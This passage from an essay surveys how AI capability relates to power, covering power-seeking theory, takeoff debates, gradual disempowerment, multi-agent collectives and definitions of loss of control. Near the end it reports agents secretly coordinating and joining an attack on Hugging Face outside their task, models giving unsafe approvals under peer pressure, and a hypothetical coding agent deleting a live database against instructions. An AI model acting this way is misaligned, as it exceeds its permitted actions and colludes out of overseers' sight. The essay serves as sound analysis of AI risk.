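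Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this on 12 models and four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. They used instructions to push each model in either direction. The measured propensity usually followed the instructions closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9 in most cases, though one model's introversion hardly responded (0.12). A propensity can therefore vary widely while the underlying model stays the same. This fits the possibility reading, although a tendency that an instruction can reverse is much shallower than a final goal. The result also means that a propensity measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

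The researchers then trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right. They scored it by how often it rated a question the model got right above one the model got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. Adding information about propensities to the 18 ability scales of Zhou and colleagues raised the score by 0.019 on benchmarks the program had not seen, and the score improved for 10 of the 12 models. On benchmarks like those in its training data, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

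These gains are small, so ignoring propensities barely worsens predictions of ordinary test scores. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and in interactions with people, but they tested neither. The measurement reading has a deeper difficulty, because a low score shows a lack of ability only if the system was trying, which depends on its goals. A high score is more reliable evidence of an ability, because a system cannot easily fake one on a well-designed test.

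### Whether power can be ranked without knowing goals

If power helps with almost any goal, an analyst can expect a capable AI to seek power without knowing the AI's values. Tarsney tests this by defining power as the range of outcomes, and of probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. The agent chooses whatever best serves its goals, which are random, with no outcome favoured in advance.

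Part of the prediction is correct. An agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers all the same options and more. If the position expands the agent's options of every kind, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually counts as a gain in power too, because a destroyed agent can only do nothing, which a surviving agent can also choose to do. But most real choices add some options and remove others.

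Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a one-in-six chance. An agent that only wants to avoid one disastrous outcome should choose the first position, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives only an 83% chance of one. An agent that wants one particular outcome should choose the second, which gives it a 50% chance of success instead of 33%. Each agent has good reason to think that its choice gives it more power.

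Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every pair and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Positions of power, like capability profiles, therefore have only a partial order. One agent's power also does not always come at another's expense. If a group of friends will accept whatever pizza topping anyone suggests, each of them has complete power over the choice of topping. Agents conflict when they want different things and will not give way.

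The ranking is most informative when near-total power is within reach. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would be very well placed to achieve its goal, whatever it was, and might accept large sacrifices or risks to gain that power. It could still decline if its prospects were already good or if it would have to sacrifice or risk too much. Tarsney adds that the goals of real AI systems may be far from random, and that their values might make them unwilling to seek power at all. If even the strongest actors cannot get close to total control, knowing that power is useful does little to predict what an AI system will do.

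## How institutions and deployment turn capability into effects

How much power an AI system could gain depends on the world around it as well as on its abilities and goals. Electricity shows how slowly a powerful technology can take effect. Factory owners first tried to replace steam with electric power without changing anything else, which did not work. The benefits came about 40 years later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that AI requires a similar reorganisation of work, which has hardly begun.

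### Capability, products and use

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the theory behind this comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so they do not mean that its effects will be small. They predict that those effects will take decades, because a gain in capability has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit:

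- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation is the development of products that people and businesses can use.
- Adoption is the decision to use a product.
- Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, laws and habits change to suit it.

In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms in general to use the tool is diffusion. A new model can raise a capability index on the day of its release without any progress in the later stages.

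Unreliability often keeps a capable model from becoming a useful product. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any of them. An employer can give the first agent some tasks but has to check everything the second one does. Narayanan's team measured accuracy and reliability in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

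Adoption is slower still where mistakes endanger people. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, quotes their example of a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that human power comes from using tools. A visitor from the ancient world would think modern people superintelligent, though human biology has changed little. AI is another tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. On this view, the important contest is between AI systems acting alone and people using AI.

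On some tasks, people may already be close to the best possible performance. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, objects that evolution had no reason to make people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they mean trained teams with good data and software, not unaided brains. That answer fails if an AI system forecasts just as well without the people, because the team is then no better than the system alone and takes longer to decide.

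### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

In September 2026 Narayanan applied the argument to AI research, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its work AI was doing. Some readers saw the chart as a sign of a coming intelligence explosion. Narayanan replied that this inference takes five steps, none of which is automatic.

| Step | Why it can fail |
|---|---|
| From delegating a task to automating it | People still have to specify the task and take responsibility for the result |
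| From automating tasks to automating a whole process | The work between tasks is essential but hard to specify |
| From automating a process to faster progress | Researchers can produce more without discovering more |
| From faster progress to recursive self-improvement | AI is weaker at open-ended research, which needs judgement and creativity |
| From recursive self-improvement to an intelligence explosion | Better AI designs do not remove obstacles outside the laboratory |

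Narayanan uses software development as a precedent for the early steps. AI now writes nearly all the code on many teams. These teams release software somewhat faster, but the benefit to users is unclear and companies still need engineers. In 2025 many people had expected this level of automation to make software output explode and engineers obsolete. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) explains that writing code comes between deciding what to build and delivering something that works for the customer. Narayanan estimates that coding was only about a third of the job. If AI made that third instantaneous and nothing else changed, a team would complete 50% more projects.

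The third step can fail because of what Narayanan calls the production-progress paradox. Individual scientists have become more productive, yet by most measures scientific progress has been slowing down. Institutions reward output because it is easy to count, whereas progress often becomes clear only in retrospect. AI could make this worse if researchers everywhere consult similar models and their ideas converge.

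*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, which is direct evidence that AI is weak at open-ended research. Narayanan does not rely on this limitation and accepts that AI could soon overcome it.

Dividing an intelligence explosion into five uncertain steps makes it look less likely than it may be, because several of the steps could fail for the same reason. An AI system with good judgement could specify its own tasks, do the work between them and choose worthwhile research, which would help with the first four steps. The last step faces a different obstacle, because a new medicine often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials with thousands of patients, and a better-designed AI system does not make a disease progress faster. But this obstacle limits what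 superintelligence could achieve in medicine, not whether AI could become superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Intelligence, knowledge and control

The slow steps in medicine are experiments. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, examined how much intelligence can achieve when experiments take time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates three things that "capability" often combines:

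- Intelligence (I) is how well a system picks hypotheses that turn out to be right, compared with other systems that have the same knowledge and computing budget.
- Knowledge (K) is what the system can find out without running experiments or gaining new permissions.
- Control (C) is the set of actions it can carry out with its present permissions, tools and physical access.

Luuk scores each from 0 to 1 and adds up three routes to an effect on the world:

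competence = IKC + KC + C

The first term is discovery, which needs intelligence, knowledge and control. The second is following known procedures, which needs little intelligence. The third is the effect of control alone, as when a leader of ordinary ability inherits an autocratic state. Luuk gives Archimedes as an example of intelligence without enough knowledge, since he could not have worked out relativity without the mathematics and measurements that came over the next two thousand years.

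Control multiplies every term, so doubling it doubles competence. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1 adds at most 50% to competence, even with complete knowledge. That 50% limit comes from giving the three routes equal weight, and Luuk presents the formula only as a schematic. The formula also describes a single moment, so it leaves out how an intelligent system could use its abilities to gain more control.

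Luuk then models discovery as a search. At each step an agent tests one hypothesis. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses would be productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

β + (1 − β)r

Suppose a superintelligent agent has a β of 0.9 and an ordinary one has 0.1. If half of the hypotheses are productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 95% and 55%, so the first agent is 1.7 times as fast. If one in ten is productive, it is 4.8 times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, its speed advantage approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two βs.

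An agent can also have a large lead without making fast progress. In one pair of simulations, Luuk added many useless hypotheses to the search. The superintelligent agent's lead rose from 1.8-fold to 7.5-fold, mainly because the ordinary agent slowed down, while the superintelligent agent went from 12 steps to 13. When each test took a hundred times as long, as it might in a laboratory instead of on a computer, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4. Compulsory approvals also narrow the lead, because both agents have to wait for them.

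The ceiling on the lead is of limited use because agents in the model can only choose what to test. They cannot design a more revealing experiment or replace several experiments with a simulation. The ceiling also depends on how well people choose hypotheses now, which nobody has measured. It is 1,000 when the comparison is with an agent that chooses almost at random. The stronger result is that necessary tests set a minimum time, however intelligent the agent is. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

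Luuk accepts that this protection is weak where an AI system can run its tests on a computer. It is also weak where the knowledge needed for a catastrophe already exists, or where dangerous equipment is already in place and only a permission prevents its use.

### How hard the predicted technologies are to build

The minimum time to develop a technology depends on how many slow tests it needs. Denain and Ho object in Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) that forecasters rarely study this. They think it quite plausible that AI will far surpass human experts once it automates AI research, but they question whether even a very large number of such systems could build the predicted technologies within a couple of years.

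One proposed method is to choose one technology, define it precisely, state assumptions about the available AI, and then estimate how long development would take. For example, the assumptions might be that the AI can do any remote job and needs one high-end chip to run. Forecasts of economic growth can't replace this estimate, because even if we knew that world output would rise a hundredfold, we still wouldn't know whether anyone could build a particular weapon.

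This kind of analysis has sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space and gunpowder could not, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Denain and Ho admit that they selected their successes and that a list of failures might look much worse. They also answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. If a billion AI systems at the level of top human experts could build nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This argument can't show what a superintelligence would be unable to do, since smarter systems might succeed where expert-level ones fail.

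They know of only one public analysis that makes such assumptions about AI. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that its capacity could double in weeks. Physical production is therefore not always slow, though the estimate assumes the robots already exist.

### Takeoff measured in physical technology

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, measures takeoff by progress in the same physical technologies. Cotra asks readers to imagine that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. The speed of takeoff is then how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields make per calendar year.

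On a fast-takeoff view, AI first improves itself for months while physical technology changes little, then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On a slow-takeoff view, AI cannot speed up its own improvement as much until machines also do the physical work behind it, such as making chips, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could cause human extinction expect no takeoff at all and think AI will speed up research modestly or only keep it from slowing down.

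Cotra thinks this disagreement explains much of the dispute about risk, now that even many sceptics expect very capable AI soon. A country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on the others if that lead put it centuries ahead in weapons, but not if it brought only a few extra months of ordinary progress. Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff and expect transformation over decades, which is much slower than even Cotra's slow takeoff.

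The measure avoids arguments about what counts as superintelligence, and a year of progress at the human pace is a more meaningful unit than a point on an index. But progress still has to be averaged across fields, which again requires choosing weights if batteries improve ten times as fast as before and spacecraft hardly at all. The measure also gives little warning of a fast takeoff, because most of the change in AI would come before these fields sped up. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* suggests that automated research could greatly speed up AI progress without most of the public or policymakers noticing at first.

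### Ways round slow institutions

Much of what slows adoption is work that a sufficiently capable AI could do, such as redesigning a business, training its staff and checking results. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) reports finding no explanation of why any particular human job, including managing other AI systems, would be beyond AI. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing a job and then train a model on the recordings. If this worked for every job, AI systems could serve as the managers and engineers needed to put AI to use, and as the salespeople needed to persuade reluctant customers.

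This objection is strong against bottlenecks caused by limited skill, but weaker against those caused by the need for authority or waiting. An AI system might write a better judgment than any judge, but the parties would not have to obey it. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* makes the same point about heads of government, whose power comes more from the authority people grant them than from their cleverness. AI could still acquire authority if people chose to grant it, and persuasion might help, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about the limits of persuasion matters more to their case than it might seem.

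Competition offers another way around such bottlenecks, because a new company can use AI from the start instead of reorganising. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this with India's drug industry in the 1990s, which avoided Western bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. But competition can also use up the gains from AI. If AI makes lawsuits cheaper to file, for example, both sides may do more legal work without settling disputes any faster.

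Governments can also choose to speed up slow institutions. Kapoor and colleagues want to reform drug testing so that patients benefit from AI sooner. If the reform worked, effects that they now expect to be slow would arrive earlier.

AI can harm people who have not adopted it. A hospital may refuse to use AI for years and still suffer an attack by criminals who used AI to find a flaw in its software. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that risks arise when someone deploys AI, but a single attacker using it may be enough to cause this kind of harm.

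### What happened in 2026

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) distinguishes the direction of change from its speed and scale. He sympathises with the sceptics and thinks it reasonable to demand strong evidence for a prediction as extraordinary as imminent superintelligence. But in his view, their best arguments show at most that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and its effects more gradual than believers expect. They do not show that believers are wrong about the direction of change, and he considers none of them conclusive.

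The believers have the better record of forecasting capability. In 2022, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI achieved one in July 2025. Williams says that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for AI up to 2026 has also held up surprisingly well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about the technology but say that Kokotajlo's predictions about its social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. The gap between his forecasts of capability and of its effects is a problem for the claim that capability largely determines power.

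Evidence from software employment also favours the slow view so far. In February 2026 the payments company Block attributed 4,000 layoffs to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor examined this and other prominent cases, and Narayanan says every company they looked at was under financial pressure and found AI a convenient explanation. Their evidence counts against the idea that mass layoffs would suddenly follow once AI could write code, but it doesn't rule out slower losses.

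Adoption inside AI companies has been much faster than it was for electricity. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. Willison guesses that the sharpest rise came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. If so, a gain in capability changed daily work within weeks. The chart shows that adoption can be this fast, but OpenAI's researchers are unusually willing users with few regulations to satisfy, so a hospital may adopt AI more slowly.

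The same companies provide a test of Narayanan's chain. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. The periods differ and the measures are rough, but much of the extra code seems not to have produced extra progress, as Narayanan would predict. Yet Williams reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Automated work has therefore led to some faster progress, and a doubling in the rate of improvement is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 view that AI was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

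Paid freelance projects are closer to ordinary work than typical benchmark tasks are. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that the share AI could complete rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Failure on five projects in six supports the view that benchmark scores overstate usefulness, but a sixfold rise in nine months suggests that this gap may not last long. Even full success on such a test would not show how many customers had started to use AI.

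The usage figures cited as evidence of slow change are older. In 2025, Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* cited estimates that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The implied gain in labour productivity was less than one percentage point. These figures predate the coding agents of 2026, so they don't measure current use.

Computer security is the clearest case of a rapid effect outside the AI companies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws on its own. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release. A theory that every important effect takes decades would not have predicted this increase.

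Narayanan and Kapoor's defenders can reply that finding flaws is work where delays should be short, because a computer can test each guess and no one has to reorganise a factory. This is fair, but AI research has many of the same advantages. Slow adoption in hospitals and courts would do little to delay an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, though it might limit what the resulting systems could do.

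The mathematical results of 2026 raise a similar problem for the slow view. In July, Narayanan said that AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Narayanan can reply that the proof took both a person and an AI system, and that computers can check proofs. Even so, the result weakens the case for assuming that humans will keep an advantage in creativity.

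None of these figures measures progress in physical technology, where the two sides differ most. A year of little progress there would be consistent with both views, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect change over decades, and on the fast-takeoff view batteries and spacecraft would improve little until AI research had already advanced a long way.

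## Accounts in which groups and markets hold the intelligence

No engineer could design and build an airliner alone, but companies do it routinely. The ability belongs to the organisation, and you would not find it by testing any one employee. Some researchers argue that advanced AI will be similar, and that forecasters who focus on a single superintelligent system are therefore studying the wrong thing.

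Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, call intelligence "high-dimensional and relational", meaning it has many aspects and depends on how minds interact. They doubt that "human scale" has a clear meaning, because people already think collectively. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not need to understand what the accounts did for the whole economy.

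In their account, each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation rather than from better individual brains. Primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated work over longer periods than any one person could. They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. Agents can already copy themselves, give each copy part of a task and combine the results.

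Individual intelligence also mattered in this history. A common explanation for the link between primate intelligence and group size is that social life favoured individuals with better brains. Chimpanzees that lived near people gained nothing from language and writing. Social organisation may explain most of what humans have achieved since they acquired language, but it needed minds able to take part in it.

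### A debate inside one model

Evans and Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote the study that supplies the essay's main new evidence, *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). It compared the written reasoning of two reasoning models with that of ordinary models on 8,262 problems. After adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its non-reasoning counterpart's to include a question followed by its answer, and 21.3 points more likely to include a switch of perspective.

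The researchers also altered a small model's internal activity while it solved arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Strengthening a pattern linked to surprise in conversation, as in "Oh!", raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. In another experiment, they rewarded a model only for correct, properly formatted answers, and it began to question itself and raise objections. A model that first studied written dialogues reached 38% accuracy after 40 training steps, compared with 28% for one that first studied monologues. A model that had studied neither eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues.

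Evans and colleagues write that this internal conversation causally accounts for reasoning models' advantage on hard problems, but the evidence is narrower than that. The alteration that doubled accuracy involved one kind of puzzle and a model with 8 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion. An AI judge also decided where one "voice" ended and another began. On transcripts of real four-person debates, it matched 69% of the words to the right speaker.

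Even if the finding holds for the largest models, all the voices come from one network with one body of knowledge. Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. If a model can usefully debate itself, that ability could equally help someone build the single powerful mind that Evans and colleagues think people are wrong to expect.

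### When a team beats a single agent

Experiments with separate agents are a better test of the social view. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with equal computing budgets. In the best case, a team did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. In the worst, a team did 70.0% worse at planning in a game where each step depends on earlier ones. Adding agents usually hurt performance when a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Agents that worked independently let many more errors through than agents with a coordinator that checked their work.

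Teams can also outperform a single model simply by using more computation. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes a test in which ten copies of a small reasoning model debated hard general-knowledge questions. Debate raised accuracy from 85% to 90% but used 14.6 times as many tokens as a single copy.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) explains why copies may gain little from talking to each other. If every agent sees the whole problem, the group can do no better than the best answer its members would have given separately. But if each agent holds a different essential fact, they can solve the problem only by communicating.

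Picking the best answer can still be very valuable. If one attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of producing at least one correct answer. The group needs a way to recognise the correct answer, which is easy when a computer can check a proof and hard when the group is deciding which experiment to run. Teams of agents have already done well on problems where a computer can check the answer. For example, a team of OpenAI's agents found a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when an outside force acts on the fluid.

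AI teams may also do well where no computer can check the answer. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports that AI teams' ideas scored so far above human teams' ideas that a typical AI idea would beat about 93% of the human ones, if scores in both groups follow a normal distribution. The AI ideas were more novel and about as useful. But the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from teamwork and how much from the underlying models.

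### Superintelligence as a collective

Genewein and colleagues treat large groups of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Such a group might be a market in which agents trade services through prices and auctions, or it might have a central planner. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, so the company would not need the layers of management that human companies do. Either kind of group might develop aims that none of its members has.

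Large numbers of agents make this route plausible even if no single agent gets past human level. If the compute available for AI, adjusted for efficiency, keeps growing tenfold a year, then in ten years developers could run ten billion times as many agents as they can today, though growth could stop well before then.

It is less clear how much such a group would gain from working as a group. Human societies gained much from specialisation. Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food. Specialisation saves resources, which can then support more specialists. But the specialists in today's AI teams are often one general model with different instructions, and most of the gain comes from working in parallel. Effective teams need complementary contributions as well as shared goals, according to *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*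 (2025), and identical copies may share goals without contributing anything different.

The engineer Eric Drexler gave an earlier version of the collective view in 2019, describing advanced AI as a large collection of services. Each service does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some develop new services. Together they could surpass people in every field, though none would have broad goals of its own. Today's leading models fit this picture only partly. GPT-6 Astra can both prove theorems and find software flaws, so many apparently separate services may run on the same model and share its faults.

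A million copies of one model with a shared memory and a single goal are hard to classify as either one mind or a society. Genewein and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing one superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. Whether the copies would all fail in the same way matters more for control, because if they would, they could not act as checks on one another.

### Institutions that no longer need people

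Evans and colleagues want institutions to constrain groups of agents. They point out that a courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, regardless of who fills them. Government AI systems with values such as fairness and openness could audit the systems that companies use, and companies' systems could check the government's.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think it matters more who fills the roles. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which has limited the damage it can do before it dies out.

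If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to serve people. People's deliberate influence also weakens, since a strike achieves little when AI can replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the change, because a company that keeps people in charge of decisions will lose business to one that doesn't. Countries face similar pressure from their rivals.

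None of this requires a superintelligent or hostile system. Every AI could do what its owner asks while people as a whole lose their influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it.

### From wages to political power

An example shows how a change in the economy can affect the state. Wages have made up about 60% of American output for over a century. Suppose a country starts with that share, workers own no capital, and the government takes 30% of all income. AI then doubles output while wages' share falls to 10%. The government starts paying workers a benefit to make up for the lost wages.

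| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income from capital, including AI | 40 | 180 |
| Tax from wages | 18 | 6 |
| Tax from capital | 12 | 54 |
| Benefits paid to workers | 0 | 28 |
| Workers' income after tax and benefits | 42 | 42 |
| Left for other public spending | 30 | 32 |

Workers are as well off as before, and the government has slightly more to spend on everything else. But the government used to get 60% of its revenue from workers and now gets 10%, while workers now get two-thirds of their income from a government benefit. If the government later halved that benefit, workers would lose a third of their income and the government would lose no income tax. Before AI, a policy that impoverished workers would have damaged the government's main source of revenue.

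Kulveit and colleagues describe redistribution as shifting the burden from one system to another. It solves the economic problem by making people depend more on the state, at a time when the state depends less on them. They compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which can give their citizens less attention. If AI also replaces soldiers and police officers, there are fewer people who could refuse an order to suppress protests.

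The change in the state can then feed back into the economy. Companies that own AI systems have more money to influence politicians and public opinion, and could press for lower taxes and fewer limits on replacing workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry's decades of influence over policy and culture as an example of this use of economic power.

### Whether people could reverse the drift

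Voters in this example still have their votes, and governments do not serve only those they need. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies pay them pensions, partly because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it became a major oil exporter. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners' societies still depend on other people's work, and that Norway still needs its workers and officials. No country has yet had a government that needs almost nobody. Kulveit and colleagues show that people would lose an important safeguard, but not that voting would fail without it.

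*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the theory includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so a society would not slide into disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects that the prospect of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues say little about how opposition might succeed, but they discuss why it might fail. People would have to use the state or the culture to defend their place in the economy, while the same pressures weakened their influence over the economy, the state and the culture. The early signs could also be reassuring. In one simplified model they present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before it can do everything. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it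 doesn't show that the opposition would win or that the conflict would do little harm.

The owners of AI systems might keep control even if workers lost theirs, which would leave most people without influence. The owners' position may not be secure either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners who leave every decision to AI because it decides better may also keep their legal rights but no longer really understand what their companies do.

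Aligned AI could help people resist. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent a person's interests and keep up with automated institutions. Honest delegates could warn voters that a new law will weaken their position, and could help millions of them coordinate. But a company could afford many more delegates than a citizen. Alignment makes a system serve whoever directs it, so alignment alone does not determine how influence is shared.

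Critics can also say that this is ordinary political failure, since lobbying, corruption and unresponsive governments are much older than AI. Kulveit and colleagues agree that the individual problems are familiar. The difference, in their view, is that every earlier regime needed people and eventually collapsed if it could not meet their basic needs. Whether that difference is decisive depends on why past bad governments ended. If they ended mainly because they needed their subjects' cooperation, AI could remove the main reason such governments end. Much of what ended them would remain if ideas, elections or foreign rivals mattered more.

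The theory also requires AI that can replace people in nearly all essential work. If AI remained unable to do some essential tasks, as in the weak-link models of economic growth, people who could do them would keep their bargaining power, however good AI became at everything else. Uneven AI abilities would therefore protect some workers for a time, and slow adoption would prolong that protection. Analysts could not tell from a rising average on a capability index when the protection was about to end.

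### Whether a group has a level of its own

Research on human teams gives some support to the idea that groups can be measured on a single scale. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) describes evidence for a general "c-factor", which predicts how well a group will do on many different tasks, much as the general intelligence factor does for individuals. The c-factor is not strongly related to the average or highest intelligence among the group's members. A group can therefore have a measurable level that testing its members separately will not reveal.

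AI agents show a partly similar pattern. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on eight aspects of teamwork, counting only tasks that a model could solve alone when given all the facts. General capability predicted much of the overall result, but models with nearly equal capability differed by up to 11 points as teammates. Grok 4.7 scored 45% at handling conflict, while the flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored at most 30%. But it scored 23% at taking initiative, while those models all scored at least 54%.

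These scores describe individual teammates, and scoring a whole team raises a further problem. *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (2026) proposes different baselines for different kinds of work. For writing one program, the fair baseline is a single agent that can think for as long as the whole team does. For a set of mathematics problems, the baseline is the number that one agent solves in repeated attempts on the same budget. A single score for how much a group adds would have to combine these comparisons, so it would depend on the mix of tasks.

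A score for a group's ability would also leave out its tendencies, which can differ from those of its members. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the leading models almost always refused unsafe shortcuts when one teammate pressed them, but pressure from a larger team led to more unsafe approvals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, although they recognised it was outside their task. METR attributed this partly to an inclination to help their peers, which a safety test of a single agent would have missed.

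Even a good measure of a whole economy's ability would miss most of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. In the example of the country that automates its work, total output and government revenue both double, so any index of what the society can produce would show a great improvement. The index would not capture the loss, which is in who can decide what the society produces and for whom.

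## What each model implies for loss of control

A society could lose control of AI gradually, as its institutions come to need people less, or suddenly, when a system becomes able to resist correction. The two possibilities call for different warnings and safeguards, and which one analysts expect depends largely on how they model capability.

People also disagree about what counts as losing control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares published definitions. Some require AI more intelligent than people, which assumes a scale of intelligence with a critical level. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The code of practice for the EU's AI Act refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the International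 AI Safety Report also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A coding agent deleting a live database against its instructions would meet a literal reading of the EU definition but not the report's definition.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. The estimates run from about $30 billion to $550 trillion. People could eventually contain the damage in eight of the 12, and the other four end in human extinction. Stix and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for events that cost more than about $1.4 billion, a figure based on a US government threshold for national emergencies, and call smaller failures deviations.

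Four models of how control could fail lead to different policies:

| Model | What triggers loss of control | Warning to expect | Measures that help | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale with a critical level | A system becomes so capable overall that people cannot stop it | The top score nears the critical level | Stop or slow development before that level | Systems with similar scores differ greatly in their ability to escape control |
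| Dangerous combinations of abilities | A system gains every ability that one way of escaping control requires | The last missing ability starts to improve | Test abilities separately and together, and hold back the missing ones | An overall score predicts danger as well as separate tests do |
| Capability with propensity and deployment context | An able system tends to act harmfully and has enough access to succeed | Small violations in tests and everyday use | Train for restraint, limit access and monitor behaviour | Training and access make no difference once a system is able enough |
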